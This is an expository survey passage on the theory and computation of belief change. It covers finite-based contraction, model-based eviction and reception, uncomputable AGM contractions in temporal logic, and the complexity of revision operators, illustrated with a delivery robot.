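A belief set is finite-based if it is the logical closure of some finite set of sentences. Hansson (2007), in *Three Approaches to Finitude in Belief Change*, argues that models of belief change should use only belief states with a finite representation, since neither minds nor computers can deal directly with infinite structures. But he considers it too strict to require, as Gärdenfors and Makinson do, that a belief set contain only finitely many non-equivalent sentences. For example, he believes that the Catholic Church has exactly one pope, so he also believes that it has at least one and at most two, at least one and at most three, and so on. No two of these sentences are equivalent, so he has infinitely many different beliefs, but this takes no special ability because they all follow from the first.

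Hansson proposes weaker requirements:

- Finite-based origin: K is finite-based.
- Finite-based outcomes: K÷p is finite-based for every p.
- Finite range: contracting K by different sentences produces only finitely many different results.

The example of the popes meets all three conditions. Hansson argues for finite range because contraction adds nothing to K, and a finite-based K cannot support infinitely many distinctions. He believes everything in the series because he believes there is one pope, so he would lose the whole series if he gave up "at most eight popes" or "at most nine popes".

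Finite range is harder to accept for other beliefs. Suppose the robot believes the lift will work every day, and the engineer then says one particular day is in doubt. The robot should be able to give up its belief about that day and keep the rest. The result then depends on which day is in doubt, but each possible result is finite-based. A machine needs finite-based outcomes, but it seems to need finite range only if it must keep or give up its beliefs together.

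Contracting a finite list gives a finite-based outcome, since what remains is also finite. Hansson's specified meet contraction does too, because full meet contraction preserves finiteness. Let k be a single sentence equivalent to K. If the agent believes p, full meet contraction by p leaves Cn({p→k}), which has a base of one sentence. This usually removes far too much, so the agent first uses a function f to replace p with a sentence f(p), and then applies full meet contraction by f(p).

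For the robot, k is b∧c∧d. To give up d, it can take f(d) to be b∨d∨¬c, which is false only in the two worlds where the battery is flat, the parcel is in room 3 and the robot cannot deliver. Full meet contraction by b∨d∨¬c admits exactly these two worlds, so the robot ends up with c∧(b↔d), the same result as under the engineer's ranking. In the locker language, the robot could not admit w alone by this method, because no sentence is false in w and true everywhere else.

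Hansson proves that on a finite-based belief set, the specified meet contractions are exactly the operations that satisfy Closure, Inclusion and finite-based outcomes. The method therefore covers every contraction suitable for a finite agent, but also many unsuitable ones, including some that fail to remove p. Whether the contraction is suitable depends on how the engineer chooses f.

An agent may also start with a belief set that has no finite base. Contraction then cannot remove just a few sentences, because an agent that gives up d must also give up d∧r for every r it believes, since each of these implies d. Hansson (2012), in *Finite Contractions on Infinite Belief Sets*, proposes confining the change to a finite-based part of the belief set that is logically isolated from the rest. A robot with endless irregular information about lockers could then change its beliefs about the lift by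 working only on those few beliefs. This construction coincides with specified meet contraction.

### Settling for the nearest finite base

*Finite Based Contraction and Expansion via Models* (Guimarães, Ozaki and Ribeiro, 2023) lets an agent request any change and then look for the nearest result it can write down. The agent receives a set of models instead of a sentence, which suits agents that learn from cases. A model is a world or, in a richer language, an interpretation. In an example from *Model Change for Description Logic Concepts* (Ozaki and Ribeiro, 2026), Araci believes that a platypus is a mammal that lays eggs. When she sees one eat an insect, she rules out a case she had considered possible, in which the animal is a herbivore.

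Guimarães and colleagues define two operations on a finite base:

- Eviction rules out the given models. It resembles expansion, because ruling out possibilities adds information.
- Reception admits the given models. It resembles contraction, and the robot in the locker example was trying to receive w.

If no finite base describes exactly the models the agent wants, eviction produces a largest finitely describable set that leaves out the unwanted models and adds no new ones. Reception produces a smallest finitely describable set that includes all the old models and the new ones. If several sets qualify, a selection function picks one. Under finite retainment, the main postulate for eviction, the agent may lose additional models only when no finite base would let it keep more of them.

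These additional losses occur in Horn logic, for example, which has facts and rules of the form "if this and this, then that", but no "or". Let e mean that the first lift works and f that the second works. A robot with no beliefs about the lifts learns that they are not both broken, so it has to evict the world in which e and f are both false. In full propositional logic it would come to believe e∨f, but Horn logic has no equivalent sentence. The nearest Horn bases are {e} and {f}, so the robot has to choose a lift and believe that it works.

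Suppose the robot chooses {e} and then has to readmit the world in which both lifts are broken. The smallest suitable Horn base is {f→e}. The robot no longer believes that the first lift works, but it now believes that if the second lift works, so does the first, although it began with no opinion about either lift.

Guimarães and colleagues therefore cannot require "model recovery", the condition that readmitting the models targeted for eviction should restore the original base. Eviction may also remove other models to reach a finite base, and readmitting only the targeted ones doesn't bring those back. The AGM postulate of Recovery fails for lists because a list may lack the sentence that would restore a lost belief, whereas model recovery fails because the language itself may have no such sentence.

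### When there is no nearest base

Sometimes an agent can keep getting closer to the change it wants without ever reaching a closest base. In an example from Guimarães and colleagues, the models are the rational numbers (fractions), and a sentence can only express that a number lies between two endpoints, inclusive. An agent with the base [0, 1] has to evict the number 1. It could move to [0, 0.9], but [0, 0.99] would keep more, [0, 0.999] more still, and so on.

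The robot in the locker example has the same difficulty when it tries to receive w. It could believe that if the depot is closed, the first ten lockers are empty. Adding the eleventh locker to that belief would bring the robot closer to its goal, but there is always another locker to add.

Guimarães and colleagues call a logic eviction-compatible if every eviction has a nearest finite base, and reception-compatible if every reception has one. Some of their results are:

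| Language | Eviction | Reception |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic, finitely many basic sentences | Yes | Yes |
| Propositional Horn logic | Yes | Yes |
| Priest's three-valued logic | No | Yes |
| Simple facts about infinitely many named things | Yes | No |
| DL-Lite_R, a simple description logic, with finitely many names | Yes | Yes |
| ALC, a more expressive description logic | No | No |

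Propositional Horn logic can describe only finitely many sets of models, so the search for a nearest base has to end. It also has contradictory bases, which describe the empty set, so there is always at least one candidate for eviction. Priest's logic has no contradictory bases. It has a third truth value, "unknown", and counts a sentence as satisfied unless it is false. If every basic sentence is unknown in a model, every other sentence is unknown too, so the model satisfies them all and no base can rule it out.

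Engineers write ontologies in description logics, of which ALC is a standard example. ALC has "and", "or" and "not", and it can describe concepts such as "a delivery that another delivery follows". Guimarães and colleagues prove that ALC ontologies are not eviction-compatible, even with finitely many names, and Ozaki and Ribeiro prove that single ALC concepts aren't either.

A chain of deliveries shows why. Suppose an engineer wants a concept that covers every delivery except one that begins an endless chain. A concept is a finite expression, so whether it applies depends only on the first n steps of the chain, for some fixed n. If it excludes the endless chain, it must also exclude a chain that stops after n+1 steps, because the two are the same up to step n. The engineer can restore this finite chain by adding "or a delivery with n+1 more after it, but not n+2". The new concept still excludes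 the endless chain and covers more than the old one. The engineer can repeat this forever, so no concept is the best.

Ozaki and Ribeiro found that ALC concepts become compatible with both operations if every change involves finitely many models, each model is a finite tree, and the vocabulary is finite. Compatibility with reception fails again if either the set of models or the vocabulary may be infinite. These limits are strict, but an engineer who corrects an ontology from a handful of examples might well stay within them. Guimarães and colleagues point out that many existing repair methods don't address how to find an optimal result, so ontology engineers often have to manage without a nearest one.

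Ozaki and Ribeiro also define revision by models, which admits some models and rules out others in one step. This is not always the same as an eviction followed by a reception, or the reverse. Their counterexample, restated here in terms of deliveries, uses a simpler language with "and" but neither "or" nor "not". An engineer starts with the concept "a delivery that another delivery follows". The engineer must revise it to cover a delivery with one urgent delivery after it and exclude an urgent delivery with two ordinary ones after it.

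If the engineer evicts first, one of the best results is "a delivery with at least three more after it". This concept no longer covers the wanted case, and receiving that case brings back the original concept, which also covers the unwanted case. If the engineer receives first, nothing changes, because the original concept already covers the wanted case. The eviction may then remove that case. The concept "a delivery that an urgent delivery follows" handles both cases correctly. Eviction could also have produced this concept, but its definition doesn't favour it, because eviction doesn't depend on which models have to stay.

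### Can a better notation help?

All these difficulties concern finite lists of sentences, but a machine could store its beliefs in another form. Klumpp and Ribeiro (2025), in *Effective AGM Belief Contraction*, study this possibility for linear temporal logic, which engineers use to specify how software and hardware should behave. Sentences in this logic describe an endless sequence of time steps, using expressions such as "at the next step", "eventually" and "always". A trace specifies which basic sentences are true at every step, and plays the role of a world.

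In one example, each step is a day and the only basic sentence is that Mauricio swims. A small diagram with states and arrows can express that he swims every two days, but no finite list of sentences in the language can. Conversely, one sentence can express that he will swim eventually, but no finite set of such diagrams has exactly the same consequences, because any finite set limits how long he can wait and the sentence does not.

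Klumpp and Ribeiro therefore define finite representation as broadly as possible. An encoding is a finite alphabet together with a function that assigns belief sets to some finite strings over it. The strings can be lists of sentences, diagrams, computer programs or anything else. Their Theorem 17 shows that no encoding covers every belief set of what they call a compendious logic. Such a logic has the usual "not" and "or", has infinitely many non-equivalent sentences, and can single out each complete, consistent belief set (one that settles every question) with one sentence. Linear temporal logic and several other logics that engineers use to verify programs are compendious.

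The proof is another counting argument. A compendious logic has infinitely many complete belief sets. An agent can be undecided among any collection of them, and different collections give different belief sets. Since an infinite set has uncountably many subsets, there are uncountably many belief sets but only countably many strings to represent them.

The locker language is not compendious, because no sentence singles out a world like w. The argument about the list of belief sets leads directly to the same conclusion for this language.

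### Contractions that no program can compute

Since no encoding covers every belief set, an engineer has to choose one that covers enough. Klumpp and Ribeiro require that every belief set the encoding covers have at least one rational contraction whose results are all covered too. A contraction is rational if it satisfies the six basic AGM postulates, and fully rational if it satisfies all eight. They call a contraction on a belief set K computable if some program, given any sentence, always stops and prints a string that represents the result. They also assume that a program can decide whether two sentences are logically equivalent.

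Their Theorem 36 concerns belief sets with infinitely many non-equivalent sentences, which they call non-finitary. For every non-finitary belief set that such an encoding covers, there is a rational contraction, and even a fully rational one, that stays within the encoding but that no program can compute. If the belief set is finitary, every rational contraction that stays within the encoding is computable.

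The proof uses what Klumpp and Ribeiro call a cleaving. This is an infinite set of sentences, no two of them equivalent, such that "x or y" is a logical truth for any two members x and y. Suppose the robot believes that the lift will work every day. Then for each n, it also believes the sentence sₙ, "it is false that the lift fails only on day n". The lift can't fail only on day 3 and also only on day 5, so at least one of s₃ and s₅ must be true. The same holds for any other two days, so the sentences s₁, s₂, s₃, ... form a cleaving. Every non-finitary belief set in a compendious logic contains a cleaving.

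Any ordering of the members of a cleaving turns a contraction rule that stays within the encoding into a new rule. To give up a sentence x under the new rule, the agent finds the first member s in the order for which x∨s is not a logical truth, and gives up x∨s by the old rule. If there is no such member, it gives up x by the old rule. The new rule is again a rational contraction within the encoding.

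Different orders lead to different contractions. If the robot has to give up s₃∧s₅, it gives up whichever of s₃ and s₅ comes first in the order and keeps the other, so anyone who knows all the results can work out the order. An infinite set can be ordered in uncountably many ways, but there are only countably many programs, so most of these contractions cannot be computed by any program.

The halting problem also gives a direct way to construct such a contraction. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. If all programs are numbered, program n can be matched with days 2n−1 and 2n. Suppose the robot has to give up the belief that the lift will fail neither on day 2n−1 alone nor on day 2n alone. If program n eventually stops, the robot admits the history in which the lift fails only on day 2n−1. Otherwise, it admits the history in which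 the lift fails only on day 2n. A ranking of histories can produce exactly these choices, so the contraction can satisfy all eight postulates.

Each of these results is easy to write down as the statement that the lift works every day, except perhaps on one particular day. But a program that computed the contraction would also solve the halting problem, which no program can do. A contraction can therefore be uncomputable even when every outcome has a finite base.

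Klumpp and Ribeiro call their result "severe and disruptive", but it proves only that some rational contractions are uncomputable, not that all of them are. A similar counting argument shows that most functions from whole numbers to whole numbers are uncomputable, yet computers can still compute useful ones such as addition. Engineers would not want a contraction that made a robot's beliefs about the lift depend on the halting problem.

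The theorem shows that the AGM postulates can't guarantee computability, so an engineer who has verified all eight still has to show that a program exists. A less expressive encoding avoids the problem only if it covers nothing but finitary belief sets, which are extremely weak. In linear temporal logic, a finitary belief set rules out only finitely many of the histories that eventually repeat, so it can't include even the belief that the lift works tomorrow, which rules out infinitely many.

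The paper's introduction claims the result for "all non-finitary logics", but the proof covers only compendious ones. It excludes many description logics because they have no contractions that satisfy Recovery. Klumpp and Ribeiro expect similar results for various logics in which Relevance can replace Recovery, but leave open whether all of them are affected.

### Contractions that a program can compute

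For linear temporal logic, Klumpp and Ribeiro also show how to build contractions that work, using Büchi automata to represent beliefs. A Büchi automaton is a finite diagram of states and arrows that reads an endless trace one step at a time. It accepts the trace if it can follow the arrows along a path that passes through marked states infinitely often. The agent believes every sentence that is true in all accepted traces. This encoding can represent everything that finite lists of sentences or finite sets of diagrams can, and more.

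To give up a sentence x, the agent chooses a second automaton that accepts at least one trace, and only traces in which x is false. It then combines the two automata into one that accepts every trace that either accepts. This is the familiar method of admitting new worlds, except that a finite automaton must be able to describe the new worlds.

Suppose the agent believes that Mauricio will swim infinitely often and has to give up that belief. It might choose an automaton for the traces in which he swims today but only finitely often overall. After combining the automata, the agent no longer believes that he will swim infinitely often. It still believes that he will swim at some point, since he does so in all the old and new traces.

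Klumpp and Ribeiro prove that the rational contractions within this encoding are exactly the ones that work this way. They also prove that such a contraction is computable exactly when a program can choose the second automaton. Programs already exist for all the other steps, such as checking whether the agent believes x and combining the automata.

To make the choice computable, they also represent the agent's preferences by an automaton. It reads two traces side by side and accepts the pair if the second is more plausible than the first. For example, a small automaton can express that the sooner Mauricio swims, the more plausible the trace. A program can then construct an automaton for the most plausible traces in which x is false. With this preference, those are the traces in which Mauricio swims today, so the agent makes the choice described above.

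The resulting contraction is fully rational and computable if the preference meets two conditions:

- Maximal cut: for every sentence that is not a logical truth, there are most plausible traces among those in which it is false.
- Mirroring: if neither of two traces is more plausible than the other, any trace more plausible than one is also more plausible than the other.

A program can check whether a given preference automaton satisfies the mirroring condition, but *Constructive Preference Relations* (Gaißer, Klumpp and Ribeiro, 2026) proves that no program can check maximal cut for every automaton.

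The proof turns computations into preferences. Given a simple kind of computer with a fixed amount of memory, it constructs an automaton that ranks each state of the computation as less plausible than the next. If the computer runs forever from some starting state, each state it reaches has a more plausible successor. Because its memory is fixed, it reaches only finitely many different states, so one sentence of temporal logic can describe them all, and maximal cut fails for the negation of that sentence. Checking maximal cut would therefore show whether the computer can ever run forever, and no program can determine that for every such computer.

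A program can eventually find a violation, if there is one, by trying one sentence after another, but it can't certify every acceptable preference. No catalogue of safe constructions can therefore be complete, because a program could then certify any acceptable preference by going through the catalogue until it found an equivalent one. Gaißer and colleagues leave open whether maximal cut remains undecidable for preferences already known to satisfy mirroring, though they suspect it does.

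They offer four constructions that are safe by design:

- A finite list of ranks. For example, rain today is most plausible, then rain tomorrow, then rain at some later time, then no rain ever again.
- "The sooner, the better", which ranks traces by how early some condition first holds and can have infinitely many ranks.
- A distance between traces and the agent's current beliefs. This extends Dalal's method, which counts the basic sentences on which two worlds differ. For two traces, the distance is the largest such difference at any single time step.
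- A combination of two rankings, in which the second breaks ties in the first.

An engineer could combine them to prefer traces in which it stops snowing for good as early as possible and, among traces with the same last day of snow, those closest to what the agent already believes. Gaißer and colleagues also show that limiting the search to rankings excludes nothing useful, because any preference automaton that satisfies both conditions sorts the traces into ranks, much like Grove's spheres.

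The Büchi method depends on being able to decide what follows from what, which is possible in linear temporal logic but not in arithmetic or full first-order logic. *Comparing Dialectical Systems* (2025) models agents that lack this ability. Such an agent gradually discovers consequences of its beliefs and revises those beliefs when a contradiction or a counterexample appears. If its beliefs are inconsistent, it will find out after finitely many steps, but if they are consistent, it may never be able to confirm that.

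## How is a revision computed, and at what cost?

A program can always compute a revision in a finite propositional language like the robot's, but not always in the infinite logics above. The time and memory the program needs depend on the operation and on whether it works with worlds or with a list of sentences.

### Revising a single formula

A program that works with worlds can join all its stored sentences with "and" into one formula, ψ. The robot's formula is b∧(b→d)∧c, which is equivalent to b∧c∧d. *Knowledge-base revision* (Papini, 2000) calls such approaches semantic and contrasts them with syntactic ones, which give more weight to the sentences somebody wrote down.

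Katsuno and Mendelzon restated the AGM postulates for this setting in 1991. Write μ for the new information and ψ∘μ for the revised formula.

| | Postulate | AGM counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | ψ∘μ implies μ. | Success |
| R2 | If ψ∧μ is consistent, ψ∘μ is equivalent to ψ∧μ. | Inclusion and Vacuity |
| R3 | If μ is consistent, so is ψ∘μ. | Consistency |
| R4 | Replacing ψ or μ by an equivalent formula gives an equivalent result. | Extensionality |
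| R5 | (ψ∘μ)∧φ implies ψ∘(μ∧φ). | Superexpansion |
| R6 | If (ψ∘μ)∧φ is consistent, ψ∘(μ∧φ) implies it. | Subexpansion |

Closure needs no counterpart, because every formula has a definite set of consequences. R4 builds in the irrelevance of syntax.

*Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl* (Aravanis, 2025) gives a full statement of Katsuno and Mendelzon's theorem, which links these postulates to rankings of worlds. A ranking orders all worlds, with ties allowed, and is faithful to a consistent ψ if the worlds ranked first are exactly those where ψ is true. An operator satisfies all six postulates if and only if each knowledge base ψ has a faithful ranking in which, for every μ, the worlds of ψ∘μ are the best-ranked worlds where μ is true.

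This is close to Grove's result about spheres, but in a finite language we can recover the ranking directly from the operator. For any two worlds v and w, some formula is true in only those two. If we revise ψ by that formula, the result must contain v, w or both. If it contains v, then v ranks at least as high as w. R5 and R6 guarantee that these comparisons form one ranking. The robot's sixteen worlds form 120 pairs, so 120 revisions determine its whole ranking.

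Such a ranking is too large to store for a knowledge base with 300 basic sentences. Entrenchment is no easier. Nebel points out in *Base Revision Operations and Schemes* that specifying it requires ordering as many sentences as there are worlds. A program therefore needs a rule that computes the ranking from ψ.

### Dalal's operator

The best-known rule of this kind is Dalal's, which ranks each world by the smallest number of basic sentences (letters) on which it differs from a world of ψ. When the robot learns ¬d, it has eight worlds to choose from. Each row below covers two of them, because the robot has no belief about the lift.

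| Battery | Parcel | Letters that change | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| charged | in room 3 | d | 1 |
| flat | in room 3 | b, d | 2 |
| charged | elsewhere | c, d | 2 |
| flat | elsewhere | b, c, d | 3 |

The robot moves to the worlds at distance 1 and believes b∧c∧¬d, so it gives up the rule b→d. Keeping the rule would mean changing b as well as d, which is one more letter. The robot would do the same if the rule were a law of physics and the sensor were broken, because the operator does not use the list and the rule is not a letter.

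Dalal's *Investigations Into a Theory of Knowledge Base Revision* offers a partial remedy. An engineer can protect a formula so that it must still hold after the revision, like an integrity constraint in a database. If the robot's engineer protects the rule, the robot in effect revises by ¬d∧(b→d). That formula is true only if the battery is flat, so the robot concludes that it is flat and still believes that the parcel is in room 3. But the engineer has to decide beforehand that no message will ever show the rule to be wrong.

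A program can compute Dalal's revision without listing worlds. For each letter in ψ, Dalal's method makes two copies of ψ, one with the letter replaced by "true" and one with it replaced by "false", and joins them with "or". For the robot, this gives c∧d when the letter is b, b∧d when it is c, and b∧c when it is d. Joining these three results with "or" gives a formula weaker than ψ, which is true when at least two of b, c and d are true. Its worlds are exactly those that differ from a world of ψ in at most one letter. The weaker formula is consistent with ¬d, so the revision is the conjunction of the two, b∧c∧¬d.

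If the message is ¬c∧¬d, the weaker formula still conflicts with it, so the program weakens the formula again. The formula now means only that at least one of b, c and d is true, and the robot ends up with b∧¬c∧¬d. In each round, the program must check consistency and can write out two copies of the formula for every letter. With 300 letters, one round could make the formula 600 times as long. Dalal therefore made no "great claims to efficiency".

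### Working from the list

A program that works with the list can instead look for the kernels, the smallest sets of stored sentences that conflict with the message. It can find them with a satisfiability solver, which takes a formula and either finds a world where the formula is true or reports that there is none. To test whether a list implies d, the program gives the solver the list together with ¬d. If the solver finds no world, the list implies d.

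For the robot's list {b, b→d, c}, the search goes as follows:

1. The solver finds no world for the whole list and ¬d, so there is a conflict.
2. The program takes out c. There is still no world, so c is not needed for the conflict and stays out.
3. The program takes out b. The solver finds a world, so the conflict needs b, and the program puts it back.
4. The program takes out b→d, with the same result, and puts it back.

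What remains is the kernel {b, b→d}. Finding one kernel this way takes one solver call per sentence, plus one.

Other kernels may remain. Suppose the list also contains s, "the spare robot is free", and the rule s→d. The program leaves out b, repeats the search, and finds a second kernel, {s, s→d}. When it leaves out both b and s, the rest of the list no longer implies d, so {b, s} is a hitting set, a set that contains a member of every kernel. Following the other branches gives three more hitting sets, each containing one or both of the rules. *Dynamics of Belief* (2015) uses the same connection between kernels and hitting sets to revise knowledge bases in Horn logic.

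With this procedure, the engineer decides which hitting set the robot should remove, so the robot can conclude that its battery is flat. One simple policy is to keep as many sentences as possible. *A Revision-Based Approach to Resolving Conflicting Information* (2012) discusses this policy alongside Dalal's operator, which counts changed letters instead of lost sentences. If the robot with the original list of three keeps as many sentences as possible, it can keep either {b, c} or {b→d, c}. If it believes only what both options imply once ¬d is added to each, it keeps c and suspends judgement about the battery.

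The number of kernels can be enormous. Suppose a building has 20 corridors with two lifts each, and the robot's list has 40 sentences, one for each lift, saying that it works. A technician reports that in at least one corridor both lifts are broken. Any set of 20 sentences with one from each corridor is a kernel, because together they imply that every corridor has a working lift, which contradicts the report. There are 2²⁰ such sets, over a million. There are only 20 largest sublists consistent with the report, because each is formed by dropping both sentences about one corridor.

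If the technician instead reports that exactly one lift works in every corridor, the counts are reversed. Each corridor gives one kernel, so there are 20 kernels but over a million largest consistent sublists. Nebel uses a case of this form to show that it is not always practical for a program to write out every sublist.

### How hard is it to find out what follows?

Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no questions by how the work needed to answer them grows with their length. A program is fast in this sense if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length. The classes that matter here are:

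- **P**: a fast program can find the answer.
- **NP**: every "yes" has a short proof that a fast program can check. An example is whether a formula is satisfiable, where the proof is a world.
- **co-NP**: every "no" has such a proof. An example is whether a list implies a sentence, where the proof is a world in which the list is true and the sentence is false.
- **Θ₂P** and **Δ₂P**: a fast program can find the answer if it may call a solver for NP problems. In Θ₂P, the number of calls grows only with the logarithm of the length, while Δ₂P allows many more.
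- **Σ₂P** and **Π₂P**: these are like NP and co-NP, except that checking the proof may itself require such a solver.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Most researchers expect these classes to be different.

The usual question about a revised knowledge base is whether a sentence q follows from it. For full meet revision, two solver calls are enough to answer it. The first checks whether ψ conflicts with μ. The second checks whether q follows from μ alone if they conflict, or from ψ∧μ if they don't.

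For Dalal's operator, a program must first find the smallest distance between a world of ψ and a world of μ. It can use a solver to check whether some pair differs on at most 150 letters, then on at most 75 or 225, and so on. With 300 letters, nine checks are enough. One more check settles whether q is false in any of the nearest worlds. This puts the problem in Θ₂P. The problem is also complete for that class, a result that *Do Hard SAT-Related Reasoning Tasks Become Easier in the Krom Fragment?* (Creignou, Pichler and Woltran, 2017) credits to Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob's 1992 work.

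Ken Satoh's operator also compares the sets of letters that change, but by inclusion instead of size. Suppose a machine fault could be explained by the failure of one component or by the failure of three others. Dalal's operator keeps only the first explanation, while Satoh's keeps both because neither set of components contains the other. Entailment under Satoh's operator is Π₂P-complete.

In one kind of list-based revision, a sentence follows if every maximal consistent sublist implies it. A consistent sublist is maximal if no other sentence from the list can be added without a conflict. Deciding whether a sentence q follows is Π₂P-complete here too. A maximal sublist that does not imply q proves that q does not follow, but checking that the sublist is maximal takes a solver. Nebel proved that sorting the list into priority groups does not raise the complexity class.

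| How the revision chooses | Does q follow? | The same question in Horn logic |
|---|---|---|
| Full meet | in Δ₂P, with two solver calls | in P |
| Dalal: fewest changed letters | Θ₂P-complete | Θ₂P-complete |
| Satoh: smallest sets of changed letters | Π₂P-complete | co-NP-complete |
| All largest consistent sublists | Π₂P-complete | in co-NP |

Horn logic makes most operators easier to compute, because a fast program can decide whether Horn formulas are satisfiable without a solver, but it doesn't help Dalal's. Suppose a robot believes that all 300 lifts in a city work, and technicians then report, for many pairs of lifts, that at least one of the two is broken. These reports are Horn sentences, but Dalal's operator has to find the smallest number of broken lifts that explains them all. This is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard. For Satoh's operator, a program can quickly find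 one acceptable set of broken lifts by assuming that every lift is broken and then restoring lifts one at a time wherever the reports still hold. Deciding what the revised beliefs entail is still hard, because there may be very many such sets.

Each of the technicians' reports mentions only two letters. Formulas whose clauses have at most two letters each are called Krom formulas, and a fast program can also decide whether they are satisfiable. Creignou and colleagues proved that Dalal's revision remains Θ₂P-complete even when every formula is both Horn and Krom.

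Answering questions about a series of revisions can be harder. *The Complexity of Nested Counterfactuals and Iterated Knowledge Base Revisions* (Eiter and Gottlob, 1993) studies statements such as "if p were true, then if q were true, r would be true", which correspond to such questions. Evaluating them is Π₂P-complete. If the inner statements may be negated, the problem becomes complete for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory but possibly a great deal of time.

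### Is AGM revision co-NP-complete?

Almeida and Casals write that AGM revision operations are "generally co-NP-complete", citing a 1998 article by Nebel. This cannot be true of deciding what follows from a revised knowledge base unless NP = co-NP.

Suppose a robot believes only b and receives the message b→α, where α is a long formula about other matters. If α is satisfiable, the message is compatible with b, so the robot adds it and keeps b. If α is unsatisfiable, the message is equivalent to ¬b, so the robot has to give up b. So checking whether the robot still believes b settles whether α is satisfiable, an NP-complete problem. The argument uses only the basic postulates, so it applies to every AGM revision. Nebel's 1994 paper, *Base Revision Operations and Schemes*, therefore describes revision as both NP-hard and co-NP-hard.

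Some narrower problems are co-NP-complete. One is ordinary entailment, which is all that revision requires when the knowledge base is empty, because a robot that starts with no beliefs and learns μ believes exactly what μ implies. Another is revision with Satoh's operator when the formulas are Horn.

Another question is whether a given world is one of the revised knowledge base's worlds. Liberatore and Schaerf (2001), in *Belief revision and update*, studied how hard this is to decide. It is co-NP-complete for the list-based revision that uses all the largest consistent sublists, according to a table in *Space Efficiency of Propositional Knowledge Representation Formalisms*, by Cadoli, Donini and colleagues (2011). If the message is true in a world that does not belong to the revised knowledge base, a short proof consists of a stored sentence that is false in that world and a second world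 where this sentence, the message, and every stored sentence true in the first world are true. The second world shows that the sublist of stored sentences true in the first world could have been larger.

For a user who wants to know what the robot believes after the message, "co-NP-complete" therefore understates the difficulty.

### How long does the revised formula get?

A program that answers many questions should ideally compute the revised knowledge base once and store it as an ordinary formula. The obvious ways of writing that formula can make it much longer than necessary. For the 20 corridors with exactly one working lift each, joining all the largest consistent sublists with "or" gives a formula with over a million parts, although it is equivalent to the technician's short message.

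Cadoli and colleagues report that for most revision operators, the shortest formula equivalent to the revised knowledge base can grow faster than any fixed power of the input's length. The result holds however the formula is written, but it assumes that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse. This hierarchy starts with P, NP and Σ₂P, and each further level may use a solver for the level below. It would collapse if all the levels from some point on were the same class, which most complexity theorists consider very unlikely.

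The proofs show what would follow if short formulas always existed. For each length n, they construct one knowledge base and one message so that every length-n instance of some hard problem corresponds to a world. Checking whether that world belongs to the revised knowledge base solves the instance. Once someone had computed the short revised formula for length n, however long that took, a fast program could solve any instance of that length by evaluating the formula in the corresponding world. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved in 1980 that if this were possible for NP-complete problems, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level.

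For Dalal's operator, a program can keep the formula short by adding letters. It writes the old knowledge base with new letters b′, c′ and d′, writes the message with the original ones, and adds that at most k of the pairs differ, where k is the smallest distance. When the robot learns ¬d, the result is:

b′∧c′∧d′ ∧ ¬d ∧ "at most one of the pairs b and b′, c and c′, d and d′ differs"

Since d and d′ already differ, b and c must be true. Every question stated in the original letters gets the same answer as before, but each further message adds another set of letters.

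Cadoli and colleagues prove that, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, the revision that uses all the largest consistent sublists can't always be represented by a short formula that gives the right answers. This holds even if the formula uses extra letters and a program first translates each question.

An operator that Winslett called "when in doubt, throw it out" avoids this growth. It keeps a stored sentence only if every largest consistent sublist contains it, so the robot with the list {b, b→d, c} keeps only c and adds ¬d. The result is never longer than the old list and the message together. The operator needs less space but can take more time, because working out which sentences to keep is hard. Deciding whether a given world belongs to the result is Σ₂P-complete, whereas it is co-NP-complete when the robot uses all the sublists.

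### What designers give up for speed

Worst-case results don't predict how long a program will take on a particular knowledge base, and satisfiability solvers work well on many large industrial problems. But a robot that has to answer within a second needs some safeguard against cases that take too long.

A designer can restrict the language, for example to Horn logic, which makes consistency checks fast but cannot express "A or B". As the table shows, restricting the language is not enough on its own to make Dalal's operator fast, and revision from all the largest sublists may still involve too many of them.

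Nebel also simplifies the choice. The engineer sorts the list into ranks by reliability. In cut revision, the robot starts at the top and keeps whole ranks until adding the next one would contradict the message, then drops that rank and everything below it. Suppose the rule b→d ranks highest, followed by the battery reading b and then the parcel report c. When the robot learns ¬d, it keeps the rule and drops b. It also drops c, only because c ranks below b.

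Linear revision is less drastic than cut revision. The robot goes through the ranks from the top and skips any rank that conflicts with what it has kept so far, so it skips b and keeps c. Linear revision needs up to one solver call per rank, whereas cut revision can find the cutting point by repeatedly halving the range, as in the search for Dalal's distance. In Horn logic, both methods are fast.

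Nebel proved that each method can produce every revision of a finite propositional belief set that satisfies all eight AGM postulates, and no others. The saving therefore doesn't make the robot less rational in the AGM sense, but the engineer has to rank the sentences finely, because one bad sentence causes all the others at its rank to be dropped. Cut revision may also need a much longer list to produce the same revisions. The most natural translation turns n ranks for linear revision into 2ⁿ−1 ranks for cut revision.

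A designer can also do some of the work in advance by compiling the knowledge base into a sentential decision diagram, a structured circuit on which a program can check consistency quickly. *Belief Revision in Sentential Decision Diagrams* (2022) shows how to carry out Dalal's revision on such diagrams by weakening the knowledge base step by step until it is consistent with the message. Compiling the diagram takes time, and the result can be exponentially larger than the original formula, so this approach is useful mainly for a knowledge base that answers many questions.

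Other implementations encode the whole problem as quantified Boolean formulas, which can express "for every" and "there is" over truth values, and use a solver for them. They write the knowledge base and the message in separate variables, then make the two sets agree as far as possible. This keeps the operator exact, but the solver may take exponential time. In August 2026, Almeida and Casals still described putting belief revision into real-world agents as the next step. They think it is now feasible because the theory of belief bases has matured and small devices have become more powerful.

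*Incremental Recompilation of Knowledge* gives up exactness by approximating the knowledge base with an upper and a lower bound. It computes the next pair of bounds in time proportional to their length. The bounds can still grow exponentially, for example if their length doubles with each message. The paper presents the pair as a new way to represent changing knowledge, and leaves it to experiments to determine how well the pair matches the situation after many changes.

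Schaerf and Cadoli's 1990s work on approximate reasoning suggests another method, in which a program reasons exactly about some letters and tolerates contradictions about the others. If the robot considers only c and e, it misses the conflict between its list and ¬d and keeps all its sentences. Once it also considers b and d, it finds the conflict. Almeida and Casals credit Chopra and colleagues (2001) with a systematic study of whether such approximate operators satisfy the AGM postulates, though Chopra and colleagues left the implementation for later.

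This method can also work as an anytime algorithm, one that has a usable answer whenever somebody stops it and a better one if it runs longer. The search for kernels can too. A robot that has to stop early removes a sentence from each kernel it has found so far, but the result is no longer guaranteed to be consistent. For example, if it has found {b, b→d} but not {s, s→d}, it may drop b and accept ¬d while the rest of its list still implies d.

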